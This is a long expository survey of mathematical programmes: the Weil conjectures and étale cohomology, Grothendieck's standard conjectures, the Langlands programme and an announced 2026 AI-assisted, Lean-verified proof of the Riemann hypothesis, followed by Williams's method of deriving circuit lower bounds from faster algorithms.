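Grothendieck began looking for the missing theory in the late 1950s and developed it with Michael Artin and others. Their *étale cohomology* uses unbranched coverings instead of small neighbourhoods. For example, squaring wraps the non-zero complex numbers twice around themselves, and this covering reveals the hole at zero. Polynomials alone can describe such coverings, so the definition also works over a finite field. The theory takes its coefficients from remainders modulo ℓ, ℓ², ℓ³ and so on, where ℓ is a prime that does not divide q, and combines them into a number system called the ℓ-adic numbers.

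By the mid-1960s, étale cohomology had a version of Lefschetz's fixed-point formula and a duality theorem that gave the symmetry of Z. It also gave the predicted Betti numbers. Only the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved. Bernard Dwork had already proved one of the conjectures, that Z is a quotient of polynomials, in 1960 without using cohomology.

### The standard conjectures

Grothendieck planned to prove the last Weil conjecture by generalising the inequality in Weil's proof for curves. Jean-Pierre Serre had already proved an analogue of the conjecture for complex varieties, where a theorem of William Hodge supplies the inequality. No such theorem was known for varieties over finite fields, so Grothendieck proposed the *standard conjectures* as a substitute. *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026) dates his proposal to around 1964.

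The standard conjectures concern *algebraic cycles*, formal sums of varieties lying inside a larger one, such as curves on a surface. Each cycle determines a class in cohomology. Slicing an n-dimensional variety with a hyperplane gives a map on its cohomology, and applying that map n − k times matches Hᵏ with H²ⁿ⁻ᵏ. *The Lefschetz standard conjectures for 4d-dimensional Kummer-type hyper-Kaehler varieties* (2025) formulates the Lefschetz-type conjecture as the claim that an algebraic cycle gives the inverse of this repeated map. The Hodge-type conjecture is that certain intersection numbers of cycles always have the expected sign, as they do in Weil's inequality.

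Together the two conjectures imply the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in every dimension, so the plan had a connecting theorem. Grothendieck also wanted to use them as the foundation of a theory of "motives", which would explain what the different cohomology theories have in common. *Motive Theory Hidden in Karaji-Pascal Triangle* (2026) quotes him as saying that their proof, alongside the problem of resolution of singularities, seemed to him "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry". But proving the Lefschetz-type conjecture requires showing that particular cycles exist, and mathematicians have few ways of constructing cycles.

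### Deligne's use of Rankin's method

Deligne bounded the eigenvalues of Frobenius directly, without constructing new cycles, using an idea from Robert Rankin's work on modular forms. In 1939 Rankin studied the coefficients τ(n) of a particular modular form. Srinivasa Ramanujan had conjectured that |τ(p)| ≤ 2p^(11/2) for every prime p. The coefficients can be positive or negative, so large ones may cancel in a sum. Rankin used a series built from their squares, where no terms cancel, so the size of the whole series limits each term. He obtained a bound with exponent 29/5, slightly weaker than Ramanujan's 11/2.

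Deligne cut the variety into a family of slices, one for each point of a line. Frobenius acts on the cohomology of each slice, and he multiplied together one factor for each slice, much as Euler's product has one factor for each prime. To prevent cancellation, he replaced each cohomology space with one built from 2k copies of it. This raises the trace of Frobenius to the power 2k, so the trace cannot be negative. The symmetries of the family show where the whole product can first become infinite. Since nothing cancels, no single factor can become infinite sooner. If an eigenvalue α ought to have absolute value q^(b/2), this gives

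|α|²ᵏ ≤ q^(kb + 1), and therefore |α| ≤ q^(b/2 + 1/(2k)).

Because k can be arbitrarily large, |α| is at most q^(b/2), and duality gives the opposite inequality. Going from the slices to the whole variety weakens the bound by a factor of √q. Deligne removed this factor in a similar way, by applying the weaker bound to products of many copies of the variety and taking roots.

Much of Deligne's argument relies on the earlier theory. In *The Weil Conjecture. I*, he says that only four of the paper's eight sections are original. The other four review Grothendieck's cohomology and Lefschetz's method of slicing varieties. Deligne had already shown that the Weil conjectures imply Ramanujan's conjecture, so his proof also settled that problem, on which Rankin had made partial progress.

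In a second paper, published in 1980, Deligne extended the theorem to cohomology whose coefficients vary from point to point. *RH and Weil II* explains that this extension can turn a question about simple coefficients on a complicated space into one about complicated coefficients on a simple space. To prove it, Deligne adapted a method that Jacques Hadamard and Charles-Jean de la Vallée Poussin had used to study the distribution of primes.

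### Stepanov's method and the short proof of 2026

In 1969, before Deligne's proof, Sergei Stepanov found a way to bound the number of points on many curves of the form y² = f(x) using little more than polynomials. Suppose q is odd and f(x) is a non-zero square for A values of x, each of which gives two points. Stepanov constructed a non-zero polynomial R that has a root of multiplicity at least M at every one of these values. A non-zero polynomial cannot have more roots than its degree, counting multiplicity, so A is at most the degree of R divided by M.

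To find R, one treats its coefficients as unknowns and writes the conditions for the required roots as linear equations. A non-zero solution exists if there are more unknowns than equations. Few equations are needed because x^q = x and f(x)^((q−1)/2) = 1 at all the relevant values, and because the derivative of x^q is zero in this number system. Choosing M close to √q gives A ≤ q/2 + c√q, where c does not depend on q. The same argument bounds how often f(x) is not a square, which gives a lower bound on A. The resulting estimate for the number of points has a worse constant than 2g. But if the estimate holds over all the fields with qⁿ elements, every α in the zeta function must have absolute value at most √q, which restores the constant 2g.

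Enrico Bombieri extended Stepanov's method to all curves in the early 1970s. His proof did not need étale cohomology, but neither did Weil's earlier proof for curves. The conjectures were harder to prove in higher dimensions, where Stepanov's method had no comparable success.

A much shorter proof of Deligne's more general theorem appeared in November 2026. Alpöge sketched the idea in a footnote to his announcement about the Riemann hypothesis, and someone posted an AI-generated account that filled in the details. Zhang (2026), in *On an Elementary Proof of Weil II*, rewrote the argument for the case of a line. It considers sums of the form

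Σ t₁(x₁) ⋯ tₙ(xₙ) ψ(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + ⋯ + xₙ₋₁xₙ),

where each x runs over the field with q elements, the functions tᵢ have absolute value at most 1, and ψ is a function that turns addition in the field into multiplication of complex numbers of absolute value 1. There are qⁿ terms, but the sum is never larger than q^((n+1)/2). The proof treats the sum as a chain of Fourier transforms, each of which increases the size of a function by a factor of only √q, and finishes with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The chain is essential. Separate pairs such as x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ would save only a factor of q^(n/4), which is too little. The estimate bounds each eigenvalue to within a factor of q^(3/(2n)), which approaches 1 as n grows.

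Zhang cautions that only the analytic core of this proof is elementary. The proof still needs étale cohomology to connect the sums with the eigenvalues, and a theorem of Deligne's to ensure that only one cohomology group contributes. This is good evidence that étale cohomology was not just an accident of the historical route, although a proof without it may still be possible.

### The standard conjectures after the proof

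Deligne's proof bypassed the standard conjectures, which remain open in general. Over the complex numbers, the Hodge-type conjecture is a theorem, and the Lefschetz-type conjecture implies the rest. *Algebraic cycles on some Fano varieties. Part II* (2026) lists the known cases of the Lefschetz-type conjecture, including curves, surfaces and abelian varieties, the higher-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. In August 2026, *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds over finite fields* (2026) completed the proof of all the standard conjectures for abelian varieties of dimension four. *An explicit form of the standard conjecture of Hodge type* (2026) shows that the Hodge-type conjecture holds for odd-dimensional hypersurfaces, but treats it as a conjecture in general.

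Two more ambitious attempts in late 2026 have not changed this. OpenAI posted papers that aimed to prove cases of the Hodge conjecture. The full conjecture would imply the standard conjectures over the complex numbers. *Rigidity, flexibility, and a sign error* (2026) discusses an error in OpenAI's argument. On 24 November, Sun (2026) claimed in *The Tate Conjecture in Positive Characteristic* to prove a conjecture that would imply the Lefschetz-type conjecture over finite fields. It is too early to treat that claim as established.

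Mathematicians also achieved part of Grothendieck's larger aim without the standard conjectures. The conjectures imply that one important kind of motive breaks up into simple pieces, a consequence Grothendieck called a "miracle". Uwe Jannsen later proved this directly.

In 1969, someone judging the programme by its planned last step would have seen little progress and might have expected a long wait. Étale cohomology was a better measure of progress, since it had already given all the Weil conjectures except one. But it did not show where the missing argument would come from, which depended on Deligne knowing Rankin's work, outside the plan.

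Grothendieck's school developed the general theory of étale cohomology to count points over finite fields. Twenty years after Deligne's proof, it was a standard part of the mathematics Wiles used in his work on Fermat's Last Theorem. The matrices modulo 3, 9, 27 and so on that he studied for each elliptic curve are another form of the curve's first étale cohomology group.

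## The Langlands programme and the 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Langlands programme is a set of conjectures connecting the symmetries of polynomial roots with highly symmetric functions called automorphic forms. The modularity of elliptic curves, which Wiles needed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, is a small part of it. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude released on 20 November 2026 uses a good deal of the same mathematics, although proving the hypothesis was not one of the programme's aims and nobody knew how to derive it from the programme's conjectures.

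### Langlands's letter to Weil

In January 1967 Robert Langlands, a 30-year-old mathematician at Princeton, sent André Weil a 17-page handwritten letter after a chance conversation. He suggested Weil read it as speculation or throw it away. Weil had it typed, and copies circulated among number theorists.

The letter concerned *L-functions*, which are relatives of Riemann's zeta function. Euler's product for the zeta function has a factor 1/(1 − p⁻ˢ) for each prime p. In an L-function of degree n, the factor at all but finitely many primes is

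1/((1 − α₁p⁻ˢ)(1 − α₂p⁻ˢ) ⋯ (1 − αₙp⁻ˢ)),

where the numbers α₁, …, αₙ depend on p. For an elliptic curve n is 2, and the two numbers add up to aₚ and multiply to p. Langlands proposed that two very different sources of these numbers lead to the same L-functions.

One source is Galois representations, like the two-by-two matrices that Wiles studied for elliptic curves. A Galois representation assigns an n-by-n matrix to each symmetry of a polynomial's roots, meaning each permutation that preserves every algebraic relation among them. Carrying out one symmetry after another corresponds to multiplying their matrices. For almost every prime p, one symmetry behaves like raising to the pth power modulo p, and the eigenvalues of its matrix are the α's. The prime determines this symmetry only up to a relabelling of the roots, which doesn't change the eigenvalues.

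The other source is *automorphic forms*, which generalise modular forms. A modular form is almost unchanged by certain two-by-two matrices of whole numbers. An automorphic form on GL(n), the group of invertible n-by-n matrices, has the same kind of symmetry under larger matrices. Other groups of matrices have automorphic forms too. Each prime p has averaging operations that turn one form into another. The relevant forms are those that each operation only multiplies by a constant, and the constants for p determine the α's.

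### Reciprocity

*Reciprocity* is the conjecture that every suitable n-dimensional Galois representation has a matching automorphic form on GL(n), with the same α's at almost every prime. The simplest interesting case is quadratic reciprocity, which Carl Friedrich Gauss first proved in 1796.

The polynomial x² − x − 1 has roots (1 + √5)/2 and (1 − √5)/2. Its only symmetry, apart from the one that leaves both roots fixed, swaps them. If we assign the number −1, as a one-by-one matrix, to the swap, then α at a prime p other than 5 is 1 if the polynomial has two roots modulo p and −1 if it has none. When p is also odd, the polynomial has two roots modulo p exactly when 5 is a square modulo p.

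| Prime p | Remainder of p on division by 5 | Roots of x² − x − 1 modulo p | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | none | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | none | −1 |
| 7 | 2 | none | −1 |
| 11 | 1 | 4 and 8 | 1 |
| 13 | 3 | none | −1 |
| 19 | 4 | 5 and 15 | 1 |

Nothing in the definition of α suggests a pattern, but there is one. The polynomial has two roots when p leaves a remainder of 1 or 4, and none when it leaves 2 or 3. So the α's come from a function that repeats every five steps, with values 1, −1, −1, 1, 0. Such a function, called a *Dirichlet character*, is an automorphic form on GL(1). Its L-function is

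1 − 1/2ˢ − 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + 1/6ˢ − 1/7ˢ − ⋯

Number theorists had settled reciprocity for n = 1 by about 1930. The modularity of elliptic curves is a case with n = 2.

### Functoriality

*Functoriality* relates automorphic forms on different groups. Langlands associated a "dual" group with each group of matrices. He conjectured that a suitable map from the dual of one group to the dual of another carries automorphic forms on the first group to automorphic forms on the second, and that the map determines how the α's change.

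For example, take a modular form and scale its two numbers at p so that their product is 1. Call them α and β. For any whole number k, functoriality predicts an automorphic form on GL(k + 1) with the numbers

αᵏ, αᵏ⁻¹β, …, αβᵏ⁻¹, βᵏ.

This is the kth *symmetric power*. If the modular form has a Galois representation, constructing the symmetric power of that representation is routine algebra, but finding the automorphic form is much harder.

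The prediction implies Ramanujan's conjecture. For every n, the α's of such a form on GL(n) have absolute value less than √p. Applied to the kth symmetric power, this bound gives |α|ᵏ < √p, and so |α| < p^(1/(2k)). Letting k grow gives |α| ≤ 1, which is the conjecture. Langlands pointed this out, and Deligne used the same device in his proof of the last Weil conjecture.

### What mathematicians had proved by 2024

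Besides modularity and the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, the programme had produced several large results. Around 2000 Michael Harris and Richard Taylor, and separately Guy Henniart, proved a version of reciprocity for GL(n) that concerns one prime at a time. Vladimir Drinfeld proved reciprocity for n = 2 over function fields, where polynomials over a finite field replace the whole numbers, and Laurent Lafforgue finished the remaining cases in 2002. Ngô Bảo Châu proved the "fundamental lemma", an identity that Langlands had expected to be a minor step but that held up work on functoriality for decades.

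James Newton and Jack Thorne then proved functoriality for every symmetric power of the modular forms described above. The American Mathematical Society called this an "astonishing proof of a landmark, sought-after case", according to *Mathematicians answer key question in grand unified theory of pure mathematics*, published by Trinity College, Cambridge.

In 2024 nine mathematicians led by Dennis Gaitsgory and Sam Raskin proved the geometric Langlands conjecture in five papers totalling more than 800 pages. This version replaces the whole numbers with a smooth curve over the complex numbers, which looks like a surface with holes. Points of the curve correspond to primes, and loops on the surface correspond to Galois symmetries, so a representation now assigns a matrix to each loop. *Sheaves*, which attach algebraic data to each point of a space, replace automorphic forms. The theorem matches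 the two sides completely, including the maps between objects on each side, but it does not settle the original conjectures about whole numbers.

Those conjectures were still mostly open in 2024. Nobody had proved reciprocity for every two-dimensional Galois representation, or functoriality for an arbitrary pair of groups. As far as anyone knew, proving all of them would still have left the Riemann hypothesis unsettled. Reciprocity can show that two L-functions are equal, but it does not locate their zeros. The zeta function is already the L-function of the simplest automorphic form on GL(1), so there was nothing to gain by using reciprocity to express it as an automorphic L-function.

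### Two partial results on the zeros

In the summer of 2026 Anthropic asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Howlett's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* reported on 12 August that Claude had failed but had made significant progress on a related problem. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part 1/2. Claude raised this lower bound to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic describes the result as an unintended by-product of the request. Claude and a member of staff formalised it in Lean.

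The percentage refers to the zeros up to a given height, as that height increases without limit, and does not mean that the problem is two-thirds solved. Even a share of 100% would allow infinitely many exceptions, provided they became rare enough. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis. About three months later, it had a proof that used a different argument.

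The second partial result came from OpenAI on 6 October. It was a proof of the "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", that for some fixed δ > 0 no zero has real part greater than 1 − δ. Until then mathematicians could exclude zeros only from a region that narrows at greater heights. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the number theorist Maksym Radziwiłł as saying that this already gives the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences. The proof contained no new concepts, and Alexander Dunn, whose techniques it used, called it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

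Less than a week later, *A quasi-Riemann hypothesis for Dedekind zeta functions* (Thorner, 2026) showed that no number field's zeta function has a zero with real part above 1 − 1/6000. A number field is a system obtained by adding roots of polynomials to the fractions. The AI system AxiomProver generated the proofs and checked them in Lean. The hardest part was formalising earlier work on *metaplectic forms*, which are automorphic forms on groups that cover a matrix group several times over. Automorphic forms had therefore helped to restrict the zeros before Alpöge and Claude finished their proof.

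### The toy problem over finite fields

Alpöge and Claude put their argument together in about six weeks, starting in early October. They modelled it on a problem over a finite field with q elements, the same one that underlies November's short proof of Deligne's theorem.

Let t be a suitable function on the field with absolute value at most 1, and let M be the sum of its values. The aim is to show that M is not much larger than √q. Consider the sum of

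t(x₁) ⋯ t(xₖ) ψ(h(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃ + ⋯ + xₖ₋₁xₖ))

over all values of h and of every x, where ψ again turns addition in the field into multiplication of complex numbers. One can work out this sum in two ways. Adding over h first gives q if x₁x₂ + ⋯ + xₖ₋₁xₖ is 0, and nothing otherwise. The total is therefore qN, where N is the sum of t(x₁) ⋯ t(xₖ) over the solutions of that equation. Alternatively, one can set aside the terms with h = 0, which add up to Mᵏ, and call the rest R. This gives

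qN = Mᵏ + R.

For each non-zero h, the sum over the x's is a chain of Fourier transforms, which is at most q^((k+1)/2). So R is at most q^((k+3)/2). This would say nothing about M if qN and Mᵏ could be huge and nearly equal, but cohomology rules that out. Over the field with qⁿ elements, each of them is a sum of nth powers of fixed numbers, all with the same sign, and the sign for qN is the opposite of the sign for Mᵏ. Nothing can cancel in qN − Mᵏ, so R limits every term separately. If α is one of the eigenvalues that make up M, then

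|α|ᵏ ≤ q^((k+3)/2), and therefore |α| ≤ q^(1/2 + 3/(2k)).

A longer chain gives a better bound, which approaches √q.

### Theta lifts in place of repeated roots

The proof for whole numbers also derives from Stepanov's method, which relies on polynomials with highly repeated roots. Mathematicians check for repeated roots by differentiating the polynomial, but there is no obvious way to differentiate a whole number, which was a long-standing obstacle to using Stepanov's idea on the primes.

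Alpöge and Claude got round it with *theta lifts*. The basic theta function is

θ(z) = ⋯ + e^(4πiz) + e^(πiz) + 1 + e^(πiz) + e^(4πiz) + ⋯,

with one term e^(πin²z) for each whole number n, positive, negative or zero. It changes only by a simple factor when −1/z replaces z, and Riemann used this symmetry in his 1859 paper to prove a symmetry of the zeta function. More general theta functions depend on elements a and b of two different groups and are symmetric under both. Given an automorphic form f on one group, integrating it against such a function produces a form on the other:

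F(b) = ∫ f(a) θ(a, b) da.

A Fourier transform has the same form as a theta lift, with an exponential such as ψ(ab) in place of θ(a, b). So for automorphic forms, a chain of theta lifts is a natural counterpart of the chain of Fourier transforms in the toy problem. Alpöge and Claude first found a construction that behaved like a double root, and adding more lifts acted like raising the multiplicity. For a sum over the primes up to X, Claude suggested a chain of about √X lifts. Stepanov similarly used roots of multiplicity about √q for a field of q elements.

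The proof needs other tools besides the lifts to produce the bound. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, lists two main ones: Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, and bounds, in the style of Iwasawa theory, on groups that measure how Galois representations can fit together. Wiles needed a bound on a group of this kind to prove modularity.

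### From a bound on primes to the zeros

These tools give an upper bound on a sum over primes. For the zeta function the sum is

G(y) = Σ Λ(n)(y/n − 1) − y log y + (1 + γ)y,

where n runs up to y, Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p and 0 otherwise, and γ ≈ 0.577 is Euler's constant. The last two terms remove the main growth of the sum. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G(y) stays within about 0.046√y of log 2π, which is about 1.838. At y = 10, for example, the sum over n is about 9.115 and G(10) is about 1.861. The difference from log 2π is 0.023, well inside the limit of 0.146.

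Each zero of the zeta function with real part b contributes to G(y) a wave whose height grows like y^b. If b were greater than 1/2, G(y) would repeatedly rise far above √y and fall far below −√y, so bounding G(y) on one side is enough to rule out such a zero. A classical argument by Edmund Landau makes this rigorous even though infinitely many waves overlap.

The proof gives an upper bound of x^(1/2 + 9ε) for arbitrarily small ε. The bound holds only in certain windows, from Y to Y^(3/2), for arbitrarily large Y. The waves are regular on a logarithmic scale, and the windows get longer on that scale as Y grows, so a late enough window contains many complete waves. To detect the waves, the proof takes an integral transform of the prime sum and differentiates it many times, which concentrates the integral on the chosen window.

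The bound on G also applies to a weighted combination of several such sums for different L-functions. All the weights are positive, so the contribution of a zero of one L-function cannot cancel that of a zero of another. If some zero had real part b > 1/2, the bound would fail for any ε small enough that 1/2 + 9ε < b, so no zeros lie to the right of the critical line. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero ρ with a zero at 1 − ρ, so none lie to the left either. The same argument proves the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which covers the L-functions of all Dirichlet characters, including the character that repeats every five steps.

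### The Lean proof

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code, in 175,187 files with about 17 million lines. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people had ever written. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that the written drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages, so a conventional version would have been no easier to read.

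Checking such a proof means establishing that the code compiles, that it proves the intended theorem, and that it does not exploit a bug in Lean. On 21 November the organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library confirmed that the theorem matched the library's existing statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The same day Rubinstein finished compiling every file and found that the results depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second checker, written independently of Lean's own, accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and theorems that the results use.

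On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a much shorter proof of the same theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines and the readable edition about 300,000. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through six checkers, and all accepted it.

Computers have checked the proof much more thoroughly than people understand it. Rubinstein's own guide, a 265-page draft written with three AI models, shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the main inequality and reduces that inequality to thirteen further statements, but it doesn't fully prove any of the thirteen. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist who blogs as Persiflage (2026) compares Alpöge to someone who has found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and concludes that the work on RH can now begin.

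### How much of the programme the proof needs

The first expert reactions suggested that the proof needs much of the Langlands programme. As Torres reports, Terence Tao wrote on the day of the announcement that the proof seemed to draw on much of the programme and of arithmetic geometry. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said that it used most of the number theory of the last 50 years. Neither had had time to study the code in detail, and a proof can draw on a field by using its theorems or only the objects it studies.

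Theta lifts belong mostly with the objects. Weil laid their foundations in 1964, three years before Langlands wrote to him, and they can be defined without reciprocity or functoriality. Galois representations attached to automorphic forms, however, need a theorem to show that they exist. Deligne proved this for many modular forms around 1970, and mathematicians working on the programme took decades to extend it to larger groups. Using these representations means using part of reciprocity, in the direction from automorphic forms to Galois representations. The proof therefore relies on at least some of the programme's theorems, but not on any of its open conjectures, since the Lean code assumes nothing beyond the standard axioms.

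It is harder to tell whether the proof needs those theorems. Alpöge expects much shorter arguments to follow, and they may not need some of the deeper results. A second proof by another route would help settle the question, but none has been accepted. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had reported problems in it.

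In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador used AI to sort the steps of five Lean proofs into 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof has steps in 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps connect different fields. The sorting relied on the names of files and theorems, so it gives only a rough measure of the proof's breadth and cannot show which results are essential. Still, the result fits Tao's statement in March 2026 that a problem like this would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between existing areas. But in October, five weeks before the proof, he said that the hypothesis was still beyond AI and suggested that humans and AI together might make further progress around 2050.

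If the theorems prove essential, the Langlands programme will have helped solve a famous problem that it was not designed to solve. That would be good evidence for developing broad theories, because they can be useful well beyond their original aims. As with modularity, it would be weaker evidence for choosing a theory to reach a particular target. Someone who joined the programme in 1967 to prove the Riemann hypothesis would have waited 59 years, with no theorem linking the work to a proof.

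If later proofs need only theta lifts and other automorphic forms, more of the credit belongs to mathematics that predates the programme. Langlands's conjectures still encouraged generations of mathematicians to study these objects, but the Riemann hypothesis would no longer be a reason to think that proving the conjectures was worth the effort.

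## Circuit lower bounds from faster algorithms

In 2010 the computer scientist Ryan Williams published a theorem connecting the search for faster algorithms with the search for circuit lower bounds, two subjects that seem to have opposite aims. It shows that a slightly faster algorithm for one problem would imply that small circuits of a certain type cannot solve another. A year later he used the theorem to prove a lower bound that direct attempts had failed to prove. The approach is still far from the larger goal of proving that P and NP are different.

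### P, NP and circuits

Complexity theorists call an algorithm efficient if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length n, such as n³. *P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that have an efficient algorithm. *NP* is the class of problems for which one can efficiently check a proposed solution. Lance Fortnow's post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying all the groups. Another example is *3-SAT*, which asks whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies every clause in a list, where a clause looks like "x or y or not z". An efficient algorithm for 3-SAT would give one for every problem in NP.

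Every problem in P is also in NP. Most theorists believe the two classes differ, but proving it means ruling out every efficient algorithm for some problem in NP.

Many researchers work with Boolean circuits instead of algorithms. A circuit is a network of AND, OR and NOT gates without loops. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so solving a problem requires a separate circuit for each length. Chukhin (2026), in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth*, notes that an algorithm running for T steps can be turned into circuits with about T log T gates. So if some NP problem needs circuits whose size grows faster than every power of the input length, then P ≠ NP.

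There are 2^(2ⁿ) functions from n bits to one bit and far fewer small circuits, so almost all functions need about 2ⁿ/n gates. It is hard to prove this for a particular function. According to Chukhin, nobody has proved that any function in NP needs more than a constant times n gates.

The oldest tool for proving that a problem is hard is *diagonalisation*. It takes a numbered list of all algorithms and defines a new one, D, that takes a number i, runs the ith algorithm on i for a limited time, and returns the opposite answer. D disagrees at least once with every algorithm that finishes within the limit, so none of them solves the same problem as D. Arguments like this prove that machines can solve more problems if they have more time, which is called the *time hierarchy theorem*. A version of the theorem also holds for *nondeterministic* machines, which can guess a solution and then check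 it. Neither version settles P versus NP, because each compares machines of the same kind, and P versus NP compares ordinary machines with nondeterministic ones.

### Three barriers

Theodore Baker, John Gill and Robert Solovay showed in 1975 that diagonalisation alone will not settle P versus NP. They gave every machine an *oracle*, a subroutine that answers any question about membership in some fixed set in a single step. Diagonalisation still works, because the diagonalising machine runs other machines without looking inside them and can pass their questions to the oracle. Theorists say such an argument *relativises*. Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle for which P equals NP and another for which they differ. The second relies on the problem of deciding whether the set contains any string of length n. A guessing machine can guess a string and query the oracle about it, but an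 ordinary efficient machine has time to query only a tiny fraction of the 2ⁿ strings. An argument that relativises would have to reach the same conclusion for both oracles, so it cannot prove that P equals NP or that they differ.

In the 1980s researchers turned to studying weak circuits directly. Johan Håstad showed that circuits with a fixed number of layers, h, need about 2^(N^(1/(h−1))) gates, up to a constant factor in the exponent, to decide whether the number of ones among N bits is odd. Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich explained in 1994 why proofs like this had not carried over to stronger circuits. Such a proof typically identifies a property that the hard function has and no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich called the proof *natural* if a sizeable share of all functions also has the property and one can test for it in time polynomial in 2ⁿ, the length of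 the full table of outputs for a function of n bits.

A natural property would break much of modern cryptography. Cryptographers believe that small circuits can compute *pseudorandom functions*, which no feasible test can tell apart from random ones. Testing for the natural property would tell them apart, because random functions would often have it and pseudorandom functions never would. So if strong enough pseudorandom functions exist, no natural proof can show that a problem lacks small circuits. Unlike relativisation, this barrier depends on an unproved assumption.

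By 1990 theorists had found arguments that do not relativise. One of these, *arithmetisation*, replaces a formula with a polynomial, turning "x and y" into xy and "not x" into 1 − x, and then evaluates the polynomial at numbers other than 0 and 1. The proof of IP = PSPACE, a theorem about interactive proofs, depends on it. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes a new oracle for which one of the theorem's consequences, about quantum computers, is false.

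Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson set out the limits of arithmetisation in 2008. They let machines consult both an oracle and a low-degree polynomial that agrees with it wherever the inputs are 0 or 1. The known arguments from arithmetisation still work in this setting, but, as with oracles alone, P equals NP for some choices of oracle and polynomial and not for others. Diagonalisation and arithmetisation together are therefore not enough to settle P versus NP, a barrier Aaronson and Wigderson named *algebrisation*.

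### Williams's argument

Williams's theorem concerns circuit satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether any input makes a given circuit output 1. Trying every input of a circuit with n inputs takes 2ⁿ runs. If, for some suitable class of circuits, an algorithm is faster than this by a factor that grows faster than any power of n, then some problem in NEXP has no polynomial-size circuits in that class. NEXP is like NP, except that solutions can be exponentially long and checking them can take exponential time.

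The proof assumes that every problem in NEXP does have such circuits and derives a contradiction:

1. The time hierarchy theorem provides a problem H that guessing machines can solve in 2ⁿ steps but not in significantly fewer.
2. For each input to H, there is a 3-SAT formula with roughly 2ⁿ clauses that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. The formula is too long to write out, but a small circuit can produce the ith clause from the number i.
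3. If NEXP has small circuits, then by a theorem of Russell Impagliazzo, Valentine Kabanets and Wigderson, every satisfiable formula of this kind has a satisfying assignment with a short description. The description is a small circuit W that outputs the value of the jth variable when given j.
4. A guessing machine guesses W and builds a circuit V around it. Given i, V produces the ith clause, looks up its three variables with three copies of W, and outputs 1 if the clause is false. W describes a satisfying assignment exactly when no input makes V output 1.
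5. V has only slightly more than n inputs, so the faster satisfiability algorithm can check it in significantly fewer than 2ⁿ steps. The machine has then solved H faster than the hierarchy theorem allows.

The required saving is small, so an algorithm that still takes almost 2ⁿ steps can be enough for the contradiction, even though it is too slow to be useful in practice.

### From the theorem to a lower bound

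Williams applied the theorem to *ACC⁰* circuits, which have polynomial size and a fixed number of layers. Besides AND, OR and NOT gates, they can use gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is a multiple of some fixed m. Researchers already had good lower bounds for prime m, but for m = 6 they could not even rule out that such circuits solve every problem in NEXP.

Williams built the faster algorithm largely from existing results. In the early 1990s Richard Beigel and Jun Tarui, building on work by Andrew Yao, had shown how to rewrite an ACC⁰ circuit as a count of how many ANDs in a moderately large collection are true, followed by a lookup of the answer for that count. Evaluating this form on all inputs together is much faster than running the circuit on each one. To save time, Williams took a small number k of the circuit's n variables, made a copy of the circuit for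 each of their 2ᵏ settings, and joined the copies with an OR. The new circuit is larger but has only n − k variables, so checking all its inputs takes about 2^(n−k) steps. He could let k be a small power of n, which saves far more time than the theorem requires.

In 2011 he published a proof that NEXP is not in ACC⁰. Cody Murray and Williams improved the result in 2018 by replacing NEXP with nondeterministic quasi-polynomial time, where checking a solution takes at most 2^((log n)ᶜ) steps for some constant c. This class is much closer to NP. The main new part of the proof was a version of step 3 that works for smaller classes.

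The argument uses diagonalisation but avoids the relativisation barrier, because its satisfiability algorithm depends on how the circuit is built, and that information is missing if the circuit calls an arbitrary oracle. It also avoids the natural proofs barrier, because it never identifies a property that many functions share.

The proof of Fermat's Last Theorem came eight years after Ribet's theorem, while Williams needed about one year to reach his result. Williams had the advantage of a flexible target. Any class of circuits with a fast enough satisfiability algorithm would have given a result, so he could look for one where the tools already existed. Wiles had to prove modularity for every semistable elliptic curve to prove Fermat's claim.

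That flexibility is also a reason not to read too much into the speed. ACC⁰ is a weak class, and proving P ≠ NP in this way would require lower bounds on unrestricted circuits for a problem in NP. Theorists know of some classes that contain, for any fixed power of n, a problem that requires circuits larger than that. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) lists several, including PP, which concerns majority votes over all possible guesses. It notes that no such bounds are known for NP, or for NE, a version of NEXP with a smaller time limit.

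### Hardness magnification

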